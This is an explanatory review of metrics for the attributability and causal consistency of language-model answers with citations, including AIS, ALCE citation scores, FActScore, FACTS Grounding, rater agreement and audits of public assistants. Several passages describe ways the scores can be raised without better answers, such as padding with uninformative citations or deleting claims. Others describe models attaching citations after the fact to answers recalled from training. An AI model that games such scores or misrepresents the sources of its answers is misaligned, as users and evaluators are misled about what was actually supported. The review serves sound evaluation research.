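# Attributability and causal consistency of language-model answers: how they are measured, how valid the measures are, and how they can be gamed

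## What is being measured: support, causal coherence and dependence on the source

A statement in a language model's answer is attributable if the evidence given with the answer supports all of it. Language models can produce fluent sentences that no document supports, an error known as hallucination. Many systems therefore show sources beside what they write, and researchers have built scores for how well the sources and the statements match. Causal consistency is a looser term for two further properties, causal coherence and source dependence. An answer is causally coherent if its causes and reasoning steps are consistent with each other and with the evidence. It is source-dependent if it would have been different had the source been different.

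Language models usually produce answers with sources through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search step looks through a collection, such as the web or a hospital's guidelines, for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. The model writes its answer from that input and marks sentences with the numbers of the passages they are based on. Those passages are the evidence. A claim is a statement in the answer that someone can check against the evidence, usually a sentence or a smaller fact within a sentence.

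*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) describes the check as deciding whether the cited evidence fully supports every claim, and notes that this has traditionally needed costly human evaluation. Researchers therefore turned to automatic judges, programs that decide whether evidence supports a claim. *Attributed Question Answering* (2022) kept human ratings as the gold standard but added a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier trained to recognise whether one text entails another, for use during system development. *Attribute or Abstain* (2024) tried three judges, each of which takes a claim and some evidence as input. The claim has to make sense on its own, so when a model had answered a question about a medical trial with "no significant difference", the researchers first expanded this into a sentence naming the treatment, the comparison and the outcome.

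Readers could in principle check answers against the cited sources themselves, but few seem to, so the checking falls to whoever scores the system. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*, a survey from February 2026, 60% of US adults reported reading the AI summaries above search results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) followed the browsing of 900 US adults through March 2025 and found that they clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, Google's name for its summaries. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems. All nine systems put references directly in the text, but click and hover rates were both below 25% for every system.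 That sample is small, but a larger trial, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), also found little checking. It randomly assigned 303 people to see answers with no citations, one or five, and people checked the links on only 193 of 1,976 cited answers. Citations still raised the trust people reported, even when the links came at random from other participants' questions.

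### Three questions about one answer

In this invented example, a user asks whether coffee is good for the liver, and the search step returns this passage: "Over ten years, adults who drank coffee every day had less liver disease than adults who drank none. The coffee drinkers also exercised more. The study only observed people, so it cannot show that coffee was the cause." The model answers, "Coffee protects the liver [1]."

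The measures assess whether the passage supports the claim, whether the causal statement stays within what the passage allows, and whether the model used the passage or recalled the claim from training.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) defines a passage P as supporting a sentence s if an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, to the statement "According to P, s". The wording need not match, and the reader may do some reasoning. For example, a passage with George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album supports the sentence that he was 25 when it came out, because the reader can work out his age from the two dates. The coffee claim fails this test because the passage expressly leaves the cause open, so a careful reader will not agree that "according to the passage,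 coffee protects the liver". A hasty reader might agree, since the passage is on the right topic and reports healthier livers.

A citation can lead to a real document that does not support the answer. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), on a medical system, uses separate scores for whether the sources named in a response match records the search returned and whether the evidence supports the response. The coffee answer would pass the first check but fail the second.

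The answer's causal coherence depends on the word "protects", which presents coffee as a cause. The passage reports only a correlation, which the coffee drinkers' exercise could also explain. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) grades this kind of error from 0 to 3. "Coffee protects the liver" would get 0, the score for asserting a correlation as a cause without any caution. A response gets 3 if it explains what would be needed to establish the cause, such as a control group.

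People make the same mistake. Chapekis and colleagues found that users clicked a search result on 8% of pages with an AI Overview and on 15% of pages without one, and they state that observational data do not allow them to make causal claims. TechSpot reported the same Pew data under a causal headline, *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*. A model can also infer a cause where the text does not report even a correlation. *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination* (2026) gives an example in which a passage mentions a lawyer arguing that an actress should stay at a clinic until a judge approves her placement, and the model infers that the argument and the approval are causally related.

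Support and causal coherence need separate scores, even though they fail for the same reason in the coffee answer. Some checkers split a sentence into smaller facts before looking them up. They would split "Coffee drinkers had less liver disease because they exercised more" into "coffee drinkers had less liver disease" and "coffee drinkers exercised more". The passage contains both facts, so the sentence scores two out of two, even though the passage doesn't support the word "because", which is never checked.

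Checking only the reasoning, in turn, misses whether the source supports the answer. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) represents the causal links in a response as arrows between statements. An arrow counts as valid if the response itself clearly expresses both statements, the dependence between them and its direction. The paper cautions that the result is not a full judgement of real-world causal correctness. An answer explaining that coffee lowers inflammation and thereby protects the liver could score well even if none of it came from the passage. When an answer has sources, its causal coherence must therefore also be checked against the evidence.

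Source dependence is harder to measure because two models can write the same sentence for different reasons. One might overstate a passage it was given, while the other reproduces a claim that appeared often in its training text and attaches the nearest citation, which is called post-rationalization. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the question of Germany's capital. A model that takes "Berlin" from the cited document produces the same output as one that draws the answer from its training and cites the document afterwards. The paper therefore defines a citation as faithful only if the cited document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

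The table applies the three questions to some possible answers, all of them citing the coffee passage.

| Answer | How the model arrived at it | Support | Causal coherence | Source dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee protects the liver. | Overstated the passage | No | No | Yes |
| Coffee protects the liver. | Recalled it from training | No | No | No |
| Coffee drinkers had less liver disease, but coffee may not be the cause. | Took it from the passage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
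| Coffee drinkers had less liver disease, but coffee may not be the cause. | Recalled it from training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coffee drinkers lived longer, but coffee may not be the cause. | Recalled it from training | No | Yes | No |

A reader who has the passage and the answer can fill in the columns for support and causal coherence. The column for source dependence requires an experiment, such as removing or altering the passage and running the model again. The trial by Ding and colleagues shows why reading the passage and answer is not enough. ChatGPT wrote the answers first, and the researchers then found the "valid" links by running each finished answer through a web search, so none of those links can have influenced the answers, however well they fitted.

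Even a document's apparent usefulness is a poor guide to how much an agent depends on it. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) took the documents a search agent had read while answering a question, deleted them one at a time and replayed the rest of each run. It measured whether the final answer got worse, whether the next search found less of the needed evidence and whether the agent took more turns. Across 23,322 documents, the rank correlation between this effect and a conventional static score of usefulness was -0.026, or practically zero.

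### The name "causal consistency"

"Causal consistency" has no single agreed measure. *CausalGPT* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for agreement between two answers to the same question. A "reasoner" model derives one answer step by step, and an "evaluator" model reaches the other by reviewing those steps and testing them against a counterfactual premise. *Nuance Matters* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines "causal epistemic consistency". A model writes factors that strengthen or weaken a given causal relationship, in order of strength, and is then asked to rank them. The score is higher the more closely the two orders agree. *AffectWorld* (Song, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), which concerns generated video, has a "Causal Consistency" task that tests whether a person's actions in a clip lead to plausible changes in the scene. A "causal consistency" score therefore means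 little unless the procedure behind it is known, and none of these three procedures compares a written answer with the passages it cites.

Source dependence also appears under other names, such as the "Causal Faithfulness Score" that *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports for clinical questions. The model answers a question and lists five concepts it relied on. The researchers then delete each concept from the question in turn and ask again. The score is the share of deletions that change the answer. The paper warns against reading it as proof of a mechanism inside the model, since a deletion can also make the question less coherent, or the model can fill the gap with knowledge from training.

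Research on models' written reasoning supports measuring coherence and dependence separately. *RFEval* (2026) requires both that a model's reasoning and answer form one consistent argument and that altering the reasoning changes what follows. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) explains that consistency alone is too weak a test because a perfectly consistent chain of steps may be either real step-by-step reasoning or an explanation composed after the fact, and only changing a step can distinguish the two. Both papers study how reasoning, rather than a retrieved passage, influences an answer, but the same argument applies to passages. Averaging the coherence and dependence scores would hide which of them was low.

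### Support and truth

A claim can be fully supported by its source and still be false. If a printing error had reversed the result in the coffee passage, an answer that coffee drinkers had more liver disease would faithfully report a false source. A true claim can also lack support. Coffee may well protect the liver, but this passage would still not support that claim.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately separate attribution from absolute judgements of factuality. They take the source as given and leave its quality to a separate evaluation. Under the rater guidelines in the paper's earlier version, *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), raters ignore whether the source is correct or trustworthy and whether the response is relevant to the question. This makes their job manageable, because they can compare a sentence with a paragraph without having to establish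 whether the sentence is true. It also means that a system can have a high attributable rate (the share of its claims or answers judged attributable) while drawing on poor sources or answering a different question from the one asked.

### When a score is valid

A valid score measures the property it stands for, so it should at least change when that property changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on a language model that judges whether responses in health conversations meet a written criterion. The test kept the conversation and the criterion fixed and reversed the response. The verdict should then have reversed too, and it did in 37.7% of 493 pairs. This judge was grading health advice, but a judge of citations could fail in the same way, and its average score would not reveal the failure.

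A score should also stay the same when only other properties change. Convergent validity is a score's agreement with other measures of the same property, and discriminant validity is its difference from measures of other properties. *CCRS* (2025) examined both for a set of RAG scores and found that answer correctness and information recall were closely correlated, so the two scores may measure the same property.

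Researchers usually check automatic judges against careful human judgement, for want of a better standard. This standard is imprecise because, as Rashkin and colleagues point out, raters differ in background knowledge and in how strictly they apply the "according to" test. Agreement with people on one dataset is also not enough, because a judge that does well on short encyclopedia passages may do badly on contracts or clinical trials. The agreement has to hold on data that nobody used to build or tune the judge.

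Finally, the score has to remain valid when someone tries to raise it. Wallat and colleagues give an example of a problem that can arise without bad intent. Asked how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*, a system cited sources for the word "novel" and for the title, which was already in the question, but not for "three months", the one fact the user wanted. Many evaluations average over all the citations in an answer, so a developer could raise the score by adding more uninformative citations like these.

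### Counting a judge's errors

Suppose people have labelled 100 claims and found 80 supported and 20 unsupported. An automatic judge accepts 72 of the 80 supported claims, a true positive rate of 90%, and rejects 12 of the 20 unsupported ones, a true negative rate of 60%. It is right on 84 of the 100 claims, but a program that accepts every claim would be right on 80. The difference is clearer in balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, which is 75% for the judge and 50% for the program.

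Some papers instead report the false positive rate, which is one minus the true negative rate, here 40%. What counts as "positive" may differ between papers. In *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination*, a false positive occurs when the model reports a causal relationship in a text that contains none.

This judge accepts 80 claims, 72 with support and 8 without. It therefore reports an attributable rate of 80%, which is correct only because its 16 errors cancel: it wrongly rejects 8 claims and wrongly accepts 8. If only 50 of the 100 claims had support and the error rates stayed the same, the judge would accept 45 supported claims and 20 unsupported ones, and report a rate of 65% when the true rate is 50%.

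Many judges give each claim a number instead of a yes or no, and the user picks a cut-off. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes such a judge without fixing the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen supported claim gets a higher number than a randomly chosen unsupported one, with ties counting half. If three supported claims get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unsupported claims get 0.6 and 0.2, the supported claim has the higher number in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

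A judge can rank claims perfectly and still give wrong verdicts. If it scored every supported claim 0.99 and every unsupported claim 0.98, its AUROC would be 1, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it would accept every claim.

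## How attributability scores are defined and calculated

Many attributability scores go back to Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a definition that Rashkin and colleagues wrote for human raters. Raters first check that a sentence makes sense to a reader who has seen only the conversation, then apply the core test, "according to P, s". "He was 25 years old" is impossible to check alone, but in a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, it means "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released". Raters compare this fuller sentence, called an explicature, with the source. An explicature is a paraphrase that a reader can understand without the conversation and that is true under the same conditions as the original.

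A sentence is attributable under AIS if it meets four conditions:

- The system supplies some part P of a collection of documents along with the sentence.
- A reader can interpret the sentence, given the earlier conversation and the time of writing.
- The explicature is a statement and not, for example, a question.
- An ordinary reader would agree that the explicature holds "according to P".

If the system answers the question about Harrison's age with "the band was The Beatles", the answer fails the second condition because readers can't tell which band "the band" refers to. The meaning of a sentence such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" also depends on when it was written.

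Raters first saw the output without its source and decided whether they could interpret all of it. They saw the source only if they could, and then decided whether it fully supported the output. Rashkin and colleagues hid the source at first because raters who can see it tend to forgive unclear wording. They also had raters judge each output as a whole, because two statements in a summary may each match the article but mislead together, for instance by giving events in the wrong order.

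The published AIS score is the percentage of interpretable outputs that raters found attributable. Because it excludes outputs that raters couldn't interpret, systems with similar scores can differ greatly in the share of all their outputs that are attributable. On one set of conversational questions, a small language model called T5 scored 82.6%, and a version with further training on the task scored 87.9%. But raters could interpret only 43.0% of the first model's outputs, compared with 99.0% of the second's. Attributable outputs therefore made up about 36% of all outputs from the first model and 87% from the second.

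### From raters to AutoAIS

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, needed a cheaper score while developing a system that finds evidence for a finished text and edits the text to match. Their human score applies AIS to each sentence and averages the results. Their automatic version replaces the rater with an NLI model, which estimates the probability that a snippet of evidence e entails a sentence s:

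auto-AIS = average over all sentences s of [the highest NLI(e, s) over all snippets e]

Before this calculation, a program rewrites each sentence so that it makes sense on its own. The sentence then gets the highest probability from any single snippet, out of at most five.

*Attributed Question Answering* applied the idea, under the name AutoAIS, to short answers with one passage each. The NLI model receives the passage, the question and the answer. An answer counts as attributable if the model gives entailment a probability of at least 0.5, and the score is the share of questions with attributable answers. The study's human score is the share of questions for which a majority of five raters found the answer both interpretable and fully supported.

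The automatic versions omit several parts of the original definition. They don't check whether a sentence is interpretable. Instead, the rewriting program assigns a meaning to an unclear sentence, and if that meaning is wrong, the judge checks a claim that isn't in the answer. The automatic versions also replace an ordinary reader's background knowledge with whatever the NLI model learned from its training data.

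The formula in *RARR* also cannot combine evidence from different snippets. If one snippet gives Harrison's date of birth and another gives the album's release date, neither snippet alone entails his age when the album was released.

Averaging probabilities also changes what the score means. An answer with five sentences at a probability of 0.6 each scores 0.6, and so does an answer with three sentences at 1 and two at 0. With a cut-off of 0.5, the first answer would score 100% and the second 60%. *Attributed Question Answering* nevertheless found that AutoAIS followed human scores closely when comparing whole systems, though much less closely on single answers.

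### The calculation, step by step

Most later scores use some version of this procedure:

1. Split the answer into claims, which may be sentences or smaller facts.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
3. Choose the evidence: the passages that the claim cites, everything the search step returned, or an outside source such as Wikipedia.
4. Have a person or an automatic judge decide whether the evidence supports the claim.
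5. Average the decisions.

The simplest result is the attributable rate:

attributable rate = number of claims that the judge accepts / number of claims that the judge checks

Suppose a user asks about visiting a museum, and the search step returns three passages. Passage A reads, "The museum opened in 1987. It closes on Mondays." Passage B reads, "Adult tickets cost £12. Children under ten enter free." Passage C reads, "Hill Street station is five minutes away on foot." The model then writes a five-sentence answer.

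| Sentence | Passage it cites | Does that passage support it? | Does any retrieved passage support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The museum opened in 1987. | A | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Adult tickets cost £12. | B | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Hill Street station is a five-minute walk away. | C | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Children under ten get in free. | A | No | Yes, B |
| 5. The café serves lunch until three. | None | No | No |

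Four of the five sentences have support somewhere in the retrieved passages, so the attributable rate against all the evidence is 4/5. Each of the other scores has its own formula.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced ALCE, a benchmark that scores citations automatically. It uses passages of 100 words and allows up to three citations per sentence. Citation recall measures how many sentences have full support from their own citations:

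recall(s) = 1 if s has at least one citation and its cited passages, joined together, support all of s; otherwise 0

citation recall = average of recall(s) over all sentences

Citation precision measures how many citations contribute to that support:

precision(c) = 1 if recall(s) = 1 for the sentence s that cites c, and c is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

citation precision = average of precision(c) over all citations

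A citation is irrelevant if it does not support the sentence on its own and the sentence's other citations are enough to support it without that citation. Gao, Yen and colleagues require both conditions to avoid penalising redundancy. If two passages each support a sentence about medical advice, a reader may find both useful.

*Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025), which adapts ALCE to documents that include more than text, describes precision as only the second condition, which checks whether a sentence is still supported after one source is removed. Taken literally, that rule would reject both of the medical passages, since the sentence is still supported when either one is removed.

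In the museum answer, sentences 1 to 3 each have a recall of 1. Sentence 4 gets 0 because passage A does not mention children, and sentence 5 gets 0 because it has no citation. Citation recall is therefore 3/5. Three of the answer's four citations support their sentence, so citation precision is 3/4.

Some papers combine the two. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) reports citation F1, the harmonic mean:

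citation F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the museum answer this is 2/3, a number that no longer shows whether the missing support or the wrong citation did the damage.

### Atomic facts

A long sentence can be partly right. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in short biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore split each response into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and checked them against Wikipedia:

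score of a response = number of supported atomic facts / number of atomic facts

FActScore = average of these scores over all prompts that the model did not decline to answer

The calculation assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the same assumptions. The second assumption is the hardest to accept outside biographies, because in an answer about a drug, the maximum dose would count as much as the colour of the tablet.

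Faithfulness in RAGAS, a set of measures for retrieval-augmented generation, is the same fraction with different evidence. As *CCRS* describes it, a language model extracts the claims from an answer, and a second step checks each one against the retrieved passages:

faithfulness = number of claims that the retrieved passages support / number of claims in the answer

If each museum sentence counts as one fact, faithfulness is 4/5. The wrong citation in sentence 4 has no effect, because this score ignores citations. *CCRS* itself does not split the response into facts. It has one language model rate, from 0 to 100, how well the whole response follows from its passages. This takes less computation, but a reader can't tell from a rating of 80 which claim lost the other 20 points.

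### Scoring the whole answer

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, is stricter. It gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) and a request that calls for a long response. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes version 2, which keeps the requests but changes the judges and their instructions.

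In version 2, a response is accurate only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support, so the museum answer gets 0 because of its claim about the café. A response also counts as inaccurate if it doesn't adequately address the request, even if the document supports every word. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge each response separately, and the benchmark averages the percentages of responses they accept.

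### How small changes move the scores

The next table shows the four scores for edited versions of the museum answer. The whole-answer score is 1 if the retrieved passages support every sentence. It omits the FACTS check on whether the response addresses the request.

| Version of the answer | Support by any passage | Citation recall | Citation precision | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4/5 | 3/5 | 3/4 | 0 |
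| Sentence 4 cites B instead of A | 4/5 | 4/5 | 4/4 | 0 |
| Sentence 4 loses its citation | 4/5 | 3/5 | 3/3 | 0 |
| Sentences 1 and 5 become one sentence citing A | 3/4 | 2/4 | 2/4 | 0 |
| Sentence 5 is gone | 4/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Sentences 4 and 5 are gone | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1 |

Correcting the wrong citation helps the reader most and raises both citation scores. Deleting the citation instead raises precision by the same amount but leaves the reader without a source. Deleting the last two sentences makes every score perfect, but parents no longer learn that young children get in free.

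Scores depend on the unit being scored. The fourth row changes only the punctuation and a conjunction, yet citation recall falls from 60% to 50% and precision from 75% to 50%. A score based on atomic facts would stay at 4/5. Whole-answer scores depend heavily on length. If each claim independently had a 95% chance of support, an answer with five claims would be fully supported 77% of the time, and one with twenty claims only 36%.

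The score also depends on whether it is averaged over responses or over facts. Suppose one response contains a single fact, which is supported, and another contains nine facts, one of which is supported. FActScore averages the two responses' scores, 100% and 11%, to get 56%, whereas pooling all ten facts gives 20%.

An attributability score depends on which evidence the claims are checked against and which denominator is used. *Cite Before You Speak* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scored an Amazon shopping assistant in four ways on one benchmark built from real conversations. The retrieved evidence supported 95.46% of the assistant's claims, and 71.13% of its citations supported their sentence. Only 52.48% of its sentences had a citation, and 50.07% of the sentences with citations had only correct ones. Multiplying the last two figures shows that about 26% of all sentences had citations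 that were all correct, yet a company could truthfully advertise 95% for the same system. The paper's discussion treats the 50.07% as a share of all generated sentences, but its formula divides by the sentences with citations.

**Partial support.** Suppose the museum answer had said, "The museum opened in 1987 and adult tickets cost £12", citing A and B, each of which supports only part of the sentence. ALCE joins the passages and finds full support. Removing either citation would leave the sentence without full support, so ALCE counts both as relevant and precision is 2/2. Zeng and colleagues count a citation as correct only if that passage alone supports the whole sentence, which gives 0/2.

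ALCE also has trouble with partial support. Suppose the sentence cites A and a leaflet, D, that contains both the opening year and the ticket price. The formula marks A as irrelevant because A supports only half the sentence and D supports all of it alone. The human raters in the same study would have given A credit for supporting part of the sentence. Gao, Yen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and attribute it to the lack of a model that could recognise partial support.

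The choice of precision formula can change how systems rank. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) reports citation precision under ALCE's definition and under its own revised one. Among seven models prompted with a few examples and given a refinement step, llama2-7b ranked first under ALCE's definition, with 61.56%, and second to last under the revised one, with 70.27%. Llama3-8b ranked second to last under ALCE's definition and first under the revised one. The precision of gpt-3.5-turbo rose from 39.54% to 72.33% under the revised definition.

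ALCE gives every uncited sentence a recall of 0, even one like "I'm happy to help". Gao, Yen and colleagues accepted this because almost all the sentences they saw contained information that needed a source. If the museum answer opened with "Here is what I found", its citation recall would drop from 3/5 to 3/6. FACTS Grounding would not penalize the opening, because it accepts claims that need no support. Citation precision would not change, because it counts only citations.

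When the passages do not contain the answer, a good system should say so. Under ALCE's formula, a refusal without citations scores 0 for citation recall, and its precision cannot be calculated. FActScore excludes refusals. ChatGPT declined to write 14.2% of the biographies that Min and colleagues requested, and excluding these refusals raised its score from 50.0% to 58.3%.

A third option is to reward correct refusals. Trust-Score, from DeCLaRe Lab's *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, combines citation recall and precision with a measure of whether the model refuses to answer when its documents don't contain the answer. In the lab's example, a model is asked where Barack Obama was born, and its documents give his date of birth but not the place. The model answers "Hawaii", adds the date and cites the document with the date. According to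 DeCLaRe Lab, earlier citation scores would have counted this answer as supported. ALCE's formula, correctly applied, would not, because recall requires support for the whole sentence and the citation does not support "Hawaii". The case for scoring refusals does not depend on this example, since citation recall would give the correct response, a refusal, no credit.

An attributability score depends on how undecided claims are counted. Suppose raters accept 70 claims out of 100, reject 10 and cannot decide on 20. The attributable rate is 70% if the undecided claims count as failures and 87.5% if they are excluded. AIS excludes uninterpretable outputs and items that raters flag as too garbled or too specialised to judge. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* is cautious with medical answers, labelling them "unsafe" if missing or conflicting information leaves a serious safety concern unresolved.

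FActScore labels facts that have nothing to do with the prompt as irrelevant but keeps them in the denominator, which lowers the score. Without them, ChatGPT's score would rise from 58.3% to roughly 65%. The same human labels can thus produce 50%, 58% or 65%, depending on how refusals and irrelevant facts are counted.

The label "not supported" covers two different failures. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) contrasts the yes-or-no decision in AIS with AttrScore, a trained judge that separates claims that contradict the evidence from "extrapolatory" claims, which go beyond it. The café sentence is extrapolatory. "Adult tickets cost £15" would be contradictory and probably more harmful to a visitor, but an attributable rate counts both errors the same way.

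### What the definitions leave out

Even a judge that made no mistakes would not measure whether the source is true, and a source can also be inconsistent. Min and colleagues found a claim that a film had brought its director "various" debut awards, which matched the text of a Wikipedia article, but a table on Wikipedia listed only one award. The raters had marked the claim as unsupported.

The formulas for support and citations also don't measure completeness. To test this, Gao, Yen and colleagues submitted the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer, citing the passage they came from. Citation recall was 98.7%, against 73.6% for ChatGPT. But the two sentences contained only 18.9% of the short answers the questions called for, while ChatGPT's responses contained 40.4%. This weakness shows up in ALCE's results only because correctness is reported separately. Training a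 system on citation scores alone gives it an incentive to write less.

Attributability scores also don't measure relevance. The FACTS check on whether a response addresses the request partly fills this gap and the one in completeness. If a model is asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and replies that the company "faced challenges", the financial report would support the reply, but *The FACTS Leaderboard* gives it as an example of a response to disqualify. But the check is pass-or-fail, so a response that covers three of the five reasons may pass and receive the same score as one that covers all five.

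None of these scores measures whether the model used the source. An answer can count as attributable even if the model wrote it before any source was found. In *Attributed Question Answering*, the language model PaLM answered questions from memory, and a search program then looked for a passage to go with each answer. Human raters found 55.6% of the answers attributable. Adding citations afterwards tends to lower the scores, though. When ChatGPT answered ALCE's questions without any passages and a program then attached the closest-matching passage to each sentence, citation recall was 26.7%, compared with 73.6% for answers written from passages.

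## Human ratings of answers and their sources

The quality of human labels limits how well they can be used to test an automatic judge. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* examined whether people can apply the AIS definition consistently. Nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad, none with a background in linguistics, rated whether each output was interpretable and, if so, whether it was attributable. Five of them rated each output. The outputs, 200 from each model, were answers in question-and-answer conversations, replies in chats about Wikipedia topics, summaries of news articles, and sentences describing tables.

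The annotators started with a pilot of 50 to 100 items and justified every rating in writing. Rashkin and colleagues read the justifications, told the annotators about common errors and revised the instructions. The annotators also collected hard cases, and the researchers ruled on them and expanded the guidelines to cover those that recurred. A project lead on the annotators' side checked samples of the ratings, approving 67% of those sampled from the first batch of summaries and all of those sampled from the fourth batch onwards.

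Simple percentages overstate agreement when one answer is much more common than the other. Two raters who each said "yes" to a random 95% of items would agree on about 90% of them. The study therefore also reports Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha is 1 if raters always agree and about 0 if they agree no more often than chance would produce.

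| Type of output | Interpretable: pairs of raters who agree | Interpretable: alpha | Attributable: pairs of raters who agree | Attributable: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational answers | 96% | 0.91 | 89% | 0.76 |
| Chats about Wikipedia topics | 93% | 0.60 | 88% | 0.79 |
| News summaries | 80% | 0.46 | 89% | 0.69 |
| Descriptions of tables | 95% | 0.84 | 92% | 0.74 |

Agreement on attribution was fairly high for all four types. The ratings also differed between systems as one would expect. A summarizer that copies sentences from the article scored 99.4%, and one that writes its own sentences scored 87.2%. Highlights written by journalists, which are the dataset's reference summaries, scored only 54.1%. One highlight said that the football club Blackpool was at the bottom of its league, which the article did not mention, perhaps because the journalist assumed that sports readers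 knew it.

Two of the study's authors then labelled 50 conversational answers and 50 summaries as experts, first separately and then by discussion. Annotators agreed with these experts less than with each other. For attribution, alpha between annotators and experts was 0.54 on the conversational answers and 0.61 on the summaries, compared with 0.76 and 0.69 among annotators. On whether a summary was interpretable, alpha between annotators and experts was -0.04, no better than chance. The experts were usually stricter. People who train together can learn the same leniency, which raises alpha without making the labels more accurate.

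Raters can rank systems consistently even when their individual labels are unreliable. Rashkin and colleagues gave 200 summaries to new raters under the original design and three variants: one dropped the question about interpretability, one replaced yes or no with a five-point scale, and one had raters judge each sentence separately. All four designs ranked the models in the same order. Yet under the original design, the raters' consensus matched the expert label on only 27 of the 50 summaries that experts had labeled. The five-point scale matched most often, 31 times when only a 5 counted as attributable, but the difference was not statistically significant.

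### Audits of public systems

In early 2023, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) applied the AIS test to four public search engines that write answers with citations: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. Each engine received 1,450 queries, including past Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. The raters were 34 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualification round with individual feedback. Each response had one rater, except for a sample of 250 that had three each. In that sample, pairs of raters agreed more than 82% of the time on every type of judgement.

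For citation recall, Liu and colleagues required a source for every statement about the outside world, however obvious. For precision, they counted a citation if it supported its whole sentence. They counted a citation with partial support only if the sentence's citations together supported all of it and none did so alone. Recall averaged 51.5% and precision 74.5%. YouChat lowered the average recall with a score of 11.1%, while the other three engines averaged 65%.

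Raters found the engines with more precise citations less useful. Bing Chat had the highest precision, 89.5%, and the lowest usefulness rating, 4.34 out of 5. YouChat had the lowest precision, 63.6%, and the highest rating, 4.62. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of -0.96 between the two measures and suggest copying as the reason, since copied text is nearly always supported by its source but may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. The explanation is plausible, but the correlation is based only on the averages of four engines, so it can't show that better-cited answers from the same engine are less useful.

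The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC later used journalists as raters. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 271 journalists from 22 broadcasters rated 2,709 answers to 30 news questions. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Among other things, the journalists rated whether the sources an assistant provided supported its claims. They could report no issues, some issues or significant issues, or answer "don't know".

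They found significant sourcing issues in 31% of all answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. In one answer, many of the figures ChatGPT gave for China's exports appeared in neither of its sources. In another, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the site, he had not made one.

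Gemini's 72% includes the 42% of its answers that had no direct link, which the audit counted as a significant issue. The other 30% or so had a link but still had a significant issue. The prompts may have contributed to the missing links, because each one told the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible. EBU suggests that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster without linking to it. Project teams reviewed the significant issues that journalists reported, which is a better way to find issues reported wrongly than issues the journalists missed. EBU doesn't report how often two journalists agreed when rating the same answer.

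**Medical assistants.** Human audits of medical answers have been smaller. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI Overviews on medical questions, two coders checked 100 statements against the pages cited for them and found 67 supported. One coder judged 60 statements and the other judged 40, so the study cannot show whether the two would have agreed.

*Promise or Precaution* examined OpenEvidence, a search assistant for clinicians. Eleven clinicians in six countries looked up ten common conditions and completed 80 evaluations. They rated about 88% of the outputs completely or almost entirely accurate; the figure for argument and evidence was 75%. The raters were the study's authors, and they scored each output as a whole rather than judging each claim and its citation separately.

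Other audits check references without checking whether they support the answer's claims. In *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management*, Kutluay and Kondil (2026) had two reviewers score 45 references for correct bibliographic details and relevance to the topic.

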